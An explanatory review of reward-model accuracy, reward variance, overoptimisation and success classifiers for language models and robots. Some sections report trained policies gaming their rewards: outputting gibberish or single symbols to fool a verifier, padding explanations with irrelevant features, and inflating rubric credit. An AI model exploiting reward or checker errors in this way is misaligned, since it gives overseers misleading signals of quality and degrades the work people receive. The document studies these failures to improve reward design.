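These constructions show that slow and fast reward models exist at almost every level of accuracy, not that accurate models are usually bad rewards. The proofs for the two extreme models assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, and all the proofs assume exact, very small updates. The result doesn't carry over to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

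### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Their gold reward model was ArmoRM, an existing reward model, which they used to relabel UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with pairs of answers. They trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts. Depending on the reward model, they replaced UltraFeedback's answers with pairs sampled from the starting policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts.

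The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores on half of the training prompts by 0.001. This preserves the ranking for each prompt, so the model is perfectly accurate, but it gives the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the policy three times with each.

The paper doesn't list the gains as numbers, but only one order of the six models fits its rank correlations after the first epoch, assuming no ties. The last column gives that order.

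| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy samples | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gold, unchanged | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

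Of the five trained models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy (accuracy on UltraFeedback's own answers) produced the smallest gain, so a developer who relied on a fixed test set would have picked the worst of the five.

The perfectly accurate model with low variance came fifth, but it is weak evidence about ordinary reward models because the researchers built it to make learning slow. The result also depends on the algorithm. They used RLOO, which compares the rewards of sampled outputs without dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would almost entirely cancel the factor of 0.001.

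The unchanged gold reward was perfectly accurate by definition, yet training with some of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster during the first couple of epochs than training with the gold reward itself. The way its scores were spread may explain this. The researchers set the total variance of each model's scores to 1, so the variances in the table are roughly the share of variation between outputs for the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share was only about a quarter. The rest was variation between prompts, which doesn't help the policy choose among its outputs.

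Razin and colleagues also correlated each property with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, and repeated the experiment with a smaller policy in four variations. The table gives Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The last column correlates the gain with the average of the variance and the two accuracies.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
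|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different reward scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Each correlation is based on six reward models, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for variance alone does so only in the first experiment. Variance predicts the rise in the training reward much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory, but a policy can raise the training reward without getting better. The combined measure does well in four of the five experiments, which suggests that a useful reward needs both accuracy and spread.

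The negative correlations for accuracy are also partly due to the design, because they include the perfectly accurate model that the researchers had weakened. Among the five trained models in the first experiment, on-policy accuracy and variance have a correlation of 0.999, so the experiment can't show which of the two made some trained models better than others.

Training lasted six epochs, which here means three passes through the prompts. Razin and colleagues note that in longer runs, the gold reward levels off sooner under the trained reward models and may then fall. They stress that accuracy is still desirable because it usually protects against overoptimisation. In their experiments, policies trained with accurate reward models also typically moved less from the starting policy to reach a given gold reward. Another model stood in for human judgement throughout, so the experiments can't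 show whether people would have preferred the resulting answers.

### Different policies favour different reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model may too. Razin and colleagues prove this with two excellent outputs and two reward models. The first model gives a high reward only to the first output, and the second only to the second. If a policy already produces the first output fairly often, it learns quickly from the first model but learns almost nothing from the second, which gives the same low reward to nearly everything the policy produces. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second output. No single ranking of the reward models is therefore right for both policies, even though the policies start with the same true quality.

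They tested the idea with four public reward models and six starting policies. The table gives the average gain in gold reward and each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
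| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The winner changes with the policy, but the model with the highest RewardBench score won four times out of six. The model with the lowest score never won and came last four times. Accuracy therefore gave some guidance when the candidates were 25 points apart.

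Some of the reversals are also fragile. The four results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct differ by no more than the variation between runs. RM-Tulu-V2-8B had a clear lead with Llama-3.2-1B, but when the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, all four reward models did about equally well with that policy.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model useful. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own reward rose more during training than any other model's did. But much of that increase brought no gain in the gold reward, and its on-policy accuracy was the lowest, at 64–68%.

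### Increasing the spread

The simplest way to increase reward variance is to multiply every reward by a constant. Razin and colleagues warn that this also amplifies the noise from estimating each update with a few samples. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards this way didn't change the trends.

Developers can instead choose prompts on which the rewards already vary. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy almost always passes or fails, or that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) supports this approach with a theorem that a prompt's expected improvement is at least proportional to its reward variance. The theorem is about the reward used for training, so if the classifier is bad, high variance might only speed up overoptimisation.

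A third option is to change how far apart the scores are. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) adjust the rewards for each group of sampled outputs to maximise their variance, while keeping the same average, staying within fixed limits and never reversing the order of two outputs. The adjusted rewards have at most three distinct values, and most outputs are at the upper or lower limit. They trained a Pythia policy on groups of eight outputs, using two of the reward models from Razin and colleagues' test. With both models, the gold reward, averaged over four runs, rose faster than with ordinary GRPO.

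Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to higher variance, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change in the overall spread. The gain more likely comes from the new shape of the reward distribution. The adjustment can also lower accuracy. If it gives four of eight outputs the top score, one a middle score and three the bottom score, 9 of the 28 pairs become ties, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as an error unless the outputs are equally good.

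A developer can also train the reward model to leave larger gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that these gaps clustered near zero, even though GPT-4 rated many of the chosen answers as clearly better. They changed the training loss to $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$, where $m$ is larger when GPT-4 rated the difference in quality as larger. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 60.8% to 61.7%.

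### Training with calibrated or cautious rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran one of the most direct tests of calibration. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with several different rewards, keeping all other settings the same. Two of the rewards came from judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model and calibrated on the same labels. The standard judge used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options as its next word. The other judge had an extra output layer and further training in decision-making. On 25,600 answers from the policy, the expected calibration error was 0.141 for the standard judge and 0.074 for the other.

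| Reward | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Standard judge | 75.5% |
| Better-calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The better-calibrated judge matched a reward based on the correct answers, even though it never saw them. But it led the standard judge by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy. Even a larger lead wouldn't have shown that calibration was the cause, because this judge also ranked answers slightly better.

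The difference was probably small for two reasons. In 57% of the groups, the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking couldn't help. Also, much of the standard judge's calibration error was underestimation, which cancels out when it applies equally to all eight answers.

The effect of spread was easier to see on hard problems, where the researchers combined the better-calibrated judge's probability with partial credit for correct steps. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, whereas grading against the correct answers would give a gap of 1. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the smaller gap led to weaker updates. The policy learned more slowly and reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when graded against the correct answers, although each method was run only once, so that difference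 could be chance.

Other researchers have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and lower the reward where it is unsure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the reduction should be. If the model gives a distribution of possible rewards for an output, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

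where $\beta$ is the KL penalty. Suppose an output's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 4. With $\beta = 10$ the cautious reward is 1.80, close to the average of 2. With $\beta = 1$ it is 0.68, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.07, close to the worst case. So the less the penalty restrains the policy, the more cautious the reward becomes. Hahami and colleagues show that several older rules for combining reward models, such as taking the average or the minimum, are limits of this formula.

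Early results from accounting for uncertainty in the reward are promising but come mostly from simple settings. In an illustration in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a policy trained on uncertain rewards had a 39% chance of ending up worse than it started, and accounting for the uncertainty reduced this to 0.15%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds.

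Pan and colleagues tested the idea on language models. Their reward model predicts a range for each answer's reward, and the algorithm reduces the advantage of answers with wide ranges, such as the buzzword-filled one in their example. They report better calibration, less reward hacking and better answers than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. They also prove that the ranges contain the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, if the policy's answers come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the ranges. That condition stops being true as training changes the policy.

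## What happens when the policy leaves the classifier's training data?

A held-out test set is usually drawn at random from the same data as the training set. In the comic-strip dataset, both sets had the same writers, the same two boys and the same kind of moral lesson. Held-out accuracy therefore estimates how well the classifier would do on similar text, and doesn't measure how it would do on kinds of text found in neither set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between a reward model's predictions on its training distribution and on the outputs of the optimised policy.

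The gap between a classifier's accuracy on labelled data and its usefulness in reinforcement learning has three causes. The policy's outputs may differ from the labelled data before training begins, as GPT-2's sentences differed from those in the comic strip. Training then moves the policy further from that data. Even if the classifier is just as accurate on the new outputs, optimisation favours the ones it overrates. A developer can measure the initial difference by labelling a few hundred outputs from the starting policy, but not the other two causes, which arise only during training.

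Changing which model writes the answers can by itself greatly affect how many errors a checker catches. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model that checked answers without a reference solution caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one.

### Why the winners are overrated

Selecting the outputs with the highest scores tends to favour those the classifier overrates. Suppose each output's score is $s = q + e$, where the true quality $q$ and the classifier's error $e$ are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This classifier ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and its errors average zero across all outputs. But if $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs has an average score of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$, of which half is quality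 and half is error.

| $n$ | Average score of the winner | True quality | Overrating | True quality if the classifier has a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

As $n$ grows, the classifier overrates the winner more, but the winner's true quality also rises, so ordinary errors make the score too high without making the outputs worse. The last column adds a flaw: one output in 1,000 has a quality of −2, but the classifier scores it 10. With $n = 10$ the flaw hardly matters. With $n = 1{,}000$ the sample contains such an output 63% of the time, and the winner is on average worse than an output picked at random. The flaw lowers accuracy on pairs by less than 0.2 points, and a test set of 500 pairs would contain about one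 flawed output.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect because, as *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, errors matter most on the outputs that the trained policy favours. In the example without the flaw, the ideal policy under a penalty of $\beta$ has an average quality of $1/\beta$, and the classifier overrates that policy's outputs by the same amount.

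Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* describes a test for this kind of error. In 2022, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that model stopped bringing higher scores from the other. The second model can reveal errors unique to the first, but not errors that both learned from the shared dataset, so the policy may start exploiting errors before that point.

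### The curve that Stiennon and colleagues found

The best-known early demonstration with human judges is a summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who varied the amount of optimisation through the KL penalty. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. As optimisation increased, the labellers liked the policy's summaries more at first, then less. The researchers suggested that the reward model might fail because it had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. The experiment can't separate the effects of drift and selection, since both increase with optimisation.

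The paper also shows that a scorer's agreement with people can fall when the policy changes. ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised starting models. On summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is chance, while the learned reward models agreed on 62%. When each scorer was used to pick the best of n summaries, quality also peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. So the scorer that agreed better with people could be optimised further before quality fell, at least when the difference between scorers was this large.

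### Length as a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that helps predict the labels but doesn't itself make an output good. Length is the most studied example. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small improvements to summaries. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which human judges preferred it. When the improvement shortened the summary, the rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for the judges.

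Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of a policy's gain in reward came from writing longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers; Stack, with upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences. They sorted outputs into bins of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the gain came from a shift towards longer outputs.

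A later experiment replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an output's length was to a target. A panel of annotators simulated by language models compared the trained policies with the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
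| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

An unchanged model would score 50%. Rewarding length alone reproduced three quarters of the gain above that baseline on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. The differences between the last two rows are well within the margin of error for 500 test prompts.

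Even if the simulated annotators like long answers, that can't fully explain the results of the policy trained on length. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave win rates of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those outputs were longer than the policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the policy's win rates on those datasets were 53% and 51%.

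A reward model that uses this shortcut also scores well on held-out data, because longer answers win more often there too. When Singhal and colleagues removed the length imbalance from Stack's training data, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Yet the policy trained with it won 57% of comparisons against the standard one, with outputs of 148 tokens instead of 257. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have rejected the reward model that produced the better policy. The same change did not help on RLCD, where the new policy won only 44% of comparisons.

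Later attempts to remove the preference for length have had mixed results. The method in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.39 to 0.24 for one family of reward models, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. The problem persists in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trains a model on legal reasoning. Outputs grew by 87 words on average until they clustered at the length limit, and over the second half of training, the training reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. Reward models can also learn stranger shortcuts, and one in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to apologies.

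### Low average error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error doesn't guarantee low *regret*, the gap between a policy's true quality and the best achievable.

Let $D$ be the distribution of the labelled outputs, let the quality $q$ and the reward $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}|r(y) - q(y)|$ be the average error. Suppose some bad outputs have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ under $D$. A reward can give those outputs the top score, match $q$ on all the others, and still have an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. A policy can then get the maximum reward by producing only those bad outputs. This proves that such a reward exists, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce it.

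| Output | Share of labelled data | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partial summary | 39% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One phrase, repeated | 1% | 0 | **1** |

The average error is 0.01. If the starting policy produces the outputs in the same proportions, its true quality is 0.74. The ideal policy's true quality is 0.80 with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.86 with $\beta = 0.1$. It falls to 0.26 with $\beta = 0.02$, because 71% of the policy's outputs are then the repeated phrase, and to 0 without a penalty. Even with only three outputs, true quality rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, similar to the pattern in the summarisation experiments.

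A guarantee is possible again if the labelled data has enough *coverage*. If every possible output makes up at least a share $c$ of the data, the policy that maximises the reward falls short of the best quality by at most $\varepsilon/c$. In the example $c$ is 0.01, so the bound is 1, which is too large to be useful, but an average error of 0.001 would limit the shortfall to 0.1. A language model has so many possible outputs that $c$ is practically zero. A weaker, more realistic condition is that the trained policy is never more than $W$ times as likely as $D$ to produce any output. The average error on its outputs is then at most $W\varepsilon$. When the labelled outputs come from the starting policy, a KL penalty keeps the ideal policy's $W$ below $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

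*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the problem can remain even with unlimited labels from the starting policy. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's outputs generally isn't the one that best fits a later policy's. The paper proposes weighting each labelled pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. The error bound for this method grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. If both answers in a pair have become ten times as likely, the pair's weight is 100, and offsetting that takes about 10,000 times as many labels.

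### Accurate verifiers that failed in training

In mathematics and programming, a *verifier* is a model or program that checks answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed test, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it as part of the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while the answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which served as the trusted judge. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish.

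| Reward | Best average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and the original verifier | 57.3 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 |

The fixed test consisted of real attempts at the problems, so it was unlikely to include anything like those outputs. The original verifier was also easy to fool with meaningless input, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suggest it may not have been strong enough. A good training run is therefore limited evidence that a verifier is safe to use with a stronger policy. High accuracy also doesn't imply fragility. A third verifier, which gave a direct verdict instead of reasoning in text first, scored 0.90 and 0.78 on the fixed test, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the trusted judge's throughout training.

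Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. The policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. One flawed reward checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Before training, it ranked 79% of test pairs correctly. After 150 training steps, the policy's explanations scored 0.940 on this reward, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. The policy trained on the flawed reward had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when three were enough. The explanations' word counts stayed unremarkable, so monitoring length would not have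 caught the padding.

In other experiments, the more accurate verifier did produce the better policy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit all three panel models rejected.

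With the weaker verifier, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. These results support choosing verifiers by accuracy, but they come from only two verifiers, with one training run each per subject.

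Even the stronger verifier was limited by its rubrics, and accuracy could not measure this limit because a perfect verifier would have applied the same rubrics. Model judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the untrained one on 78% when they judged without rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

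Researchers disagree about how readily policies exploit such errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites some work in which training is robust to verifier errors and any exploitation comes from the base model, and other work in which training amplifies exploitation. In its own experiments, exploitation increased as more prompts shared the same error, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes the question as still largely unexplored in robotics.

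### Keeping the policy where the classifier works

A developer can still use an imperfect classifier by limiting how far the policy moves, stopping training in time, or updating the classifier, though each option has drawbacks.

**A stronger KL penalty** limits how much the policy improves. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the policies won only 43–45% of comparisons with the standard ones, not far above the untrained models' 37–42%. The change halved the length of outputs on WebGPT but had almost no effect on length on Stack or RLCD. Researchers disagree about whether a stronger penalty does more than slow training down. Lambert writes that it reduces overoptimisation at a given distance from the starting policy, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit in their experiments.

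The penalty also fails when the exploit is close to the starting policy. If 1% of the starting outputs have some overrated feature, a policy that always produces such outputs has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.46 points of reward, so the policy still gains if the feature adds a full point. Padding and stock phrases are common enough to incur only a small penalty.

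Early stopping requires a measure of true quality, because the training reward doesn't show when quality starts to fall. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked long before. People could judge each checkpoint instead, but even 500 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a decline may be well advanced before they detect it.

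Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the signal and the panel's score both follow the rubric, so neither would have shown that judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model. Stopping early also can't recover the gains a better reward would have produced. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293, while the one trained with the stronger verifier reached 0.316.

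Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs address the cause most directly, but they take time and money. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours to label. New labels may also be needed often. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a correct checker on every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse took a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded trigger.

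Retraining can also leave other weaknesses in place. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers retrained a judge on inputs that had fooled it, which cut its average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. A new search then found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time. New labels also cannot remove a bias that the labellers share.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get the benefit of fresh labels without collecting any. They retrained the reward model on the old labels with new weights, and measured the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In one set of summarisation runs, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% to 71.7%, as judged by a gold reward model. Moving the penalty's reference point alone, with the original reward model left in place, raised it to 67.5%. The reweighting was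 also very mild, because they raised each weight to the power of 0.001 to keep the estimates stable, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from letting the policy move further, with a classifier that had seen no new examples.

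## When do small success classifiers work as rewards for robots?

Small reward classifiers have some of their best results in robotics. In one set of experiments from 2024, most of the classifiers were trained on about 1,200 images each, and the robots trained with them succeeded in all 100 test attempts at tasks such as fitting a memory card into a computer. Such tasks are easier to judge than text because success is often visible and narrowly defined, such as whether the card is in its slot. The labels also usually come from the robot's operator rather than a crowd. For both reasons, they contain few of the mistakes and differences of taste that affect crowd judgements of text.

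In the basic method, the operator records camera images of the robot at work and marks each one as a success or a failure. A neural network learns to predict the mark, then judges new images during reinforcement learning. The reward is its yes-or-no decision, its predicted probability of success or the logarithm of that probability. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the log-probability because it often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success. A network's output can also jump abruptly from "failure" to "success". To smooth the change, the researchers trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. This helped on two of three simulated tasks and slightly hurt on the third, so they kept it as an option.

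### How policies fool a fixed classifier

A robot that learns by trial and error will put objects in positions the operator never photographed. If the classifier mistakes one of these for success, the policy learns to return to it. Singh and colleagues argue that a classifier trained once can avoid this only if its failure examples cover every state the robot might reach, which is rarely practical.

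They tested the problem on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book into a gap on a shelf. They supplied 80 images of success for each task. A policy trained with a fixed classifier never succeeded at any of them. The paper reports no held-out accuracy for the classifiers, so the failure can't be compared with a test score.

Some of the failures on the real robot may have come from a lack of guidance, though, and not from false positives. In a simulated door-opening task, nearly every run failed with the fixed classifier, but so did nearly every run with the true yes-or-no reward, which is perfectly accurate but stays constant until the door is open.

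### Asking a person about the highest-scoring images

Singh and colleagues' first remedy has the robot ask for labels during training:

1. Train the classifier on the initial examples.
2. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps, with the classifier's log-probability as the reward.
3. Of all the images recorded since the last question, pick the one with the highest predicted probability of success.
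4. Ask a person whether it shows a success, add the answer to the training data and update the classifier.
5. Go back to step 2.

A more common rule is to ask about the images on which the classifier is least certain. The researchers found that this worked less well, because their goal was to remove the false positives that a policy learns to exploit, not to classify every image correctly. The person answered 25 to 75 questions per task, covering less than 0.5% of the images the robot recorded.

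### Treating every visited state as a failure

The other remedy is variational inverse control with events (VICE), from a 2018 paper by Fu and colleagues. The user answers no questions and supplies only examples of success, and the program labels every state the policy visits as a failure. After each round of training, the program retrains the classifier to separate the two groups. If the policy finds an image that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, it returns there often. The image then enters the training data many times as a failure, and its reward falls.

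*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a free software package for training robots, offers this method alongside an ordinary fixed classifier. The paper compares the method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes while another learns to detect them.

The drawback is that a policy that improves also visits real successes, and the program labels those as failures too. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and visited images. If an image $s$ makes up a share $e(s)$ of the examples and $v(s)$ of the visited images, the best possible classifier gives it a success probability of

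$$D(s) = \frac{e(s)}{e(s)+v(s)}.$$

Suppose that two gaps are equally acceptable in the bookshelf task. The left gap appears in 10% of the examples and the right gap in 90%. The policy currently fills the left gap in 40% of visited images and the right gap in 30%, and fails in the rest. The classifier then gives a correctly shelved book a probability of 0.2 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so training pushes the policy away from an acceptable result. A kind of success missing from the examples would get a probability of zero.

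If the policy reproduces the examples exactly, $D$ is one half everywhere and the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy on its training labels is then 50%, even though the policy has learned the task. Fu and colleagues' formula corrects for how likely the policy was to take each action, but not for how often it reaches each state.

Using many examples reduces the problem, but according to Singh and colleagues, the original method typically needed thousands of success images, and sometimes about 50,000. Instead of collecting that many, they combined the method with their questions. An image that the person confirms as a success joins the examples, while a "no" changes nothing because the program already counts the image as a failure. The table gives success rates on the real robot.

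| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Visited states as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The difference between the last two columns comes entirely from images that a person confirmed as successes. This fits with mislabelled successes having limited the policy's performance, although more examples of success would probably have helped anyway. Each figure is based on only ten attempts, so a measured rate of 60% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. But the combined method also did best, or tied for best, on all three simulated tasks, where the researchers trained five policies with each method.

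### Classifiers with 95–99% accuracy

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained their classifiers before reinforcement learning began and relied on people to help the policy. For each task, an operator steered the robot and clicked a button when it succeeded. This typically produced 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. For some tasks, they also recorded images of the classifier's false positives and false negatives. Each classifier was a small image-recognition network, already trained on ordinary photographs, with two new layers on top.

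The table compares each classifier's accuracy with the results. The imitation policies learned only from human demonstrations and, in most tasks, corrections.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 97% | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Install solid-state drive | 95% | 1 h | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in USB cable | 96% | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
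| Clip cable into place | 97% | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Fit top panel of shelf | 95% | 1 h | 35% | 100% |
| Assemble car dashboard | 98% | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Pass object between two arms | 99% | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% |
| Fit timing belt | 96% | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Flip object in pan | 97% | 1 h | 46% | 100% |

The robot also reached 100% success on the shelf's two side panels, where classifier accuracy was 97%. It did the same on a task in which it whips a block out of a Jenga tower, but a person judged every attempt instead of a classifier.

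These results show that a small classifier can be good enough, but we can't tell whether a more accurate one would be better, because every policy reached the same success rate. We can't tell from training time either. The two least accurate classifiers were used in two of the shortest runs, and the most accurate in one of the longest, probably because some tasks are harder than others.

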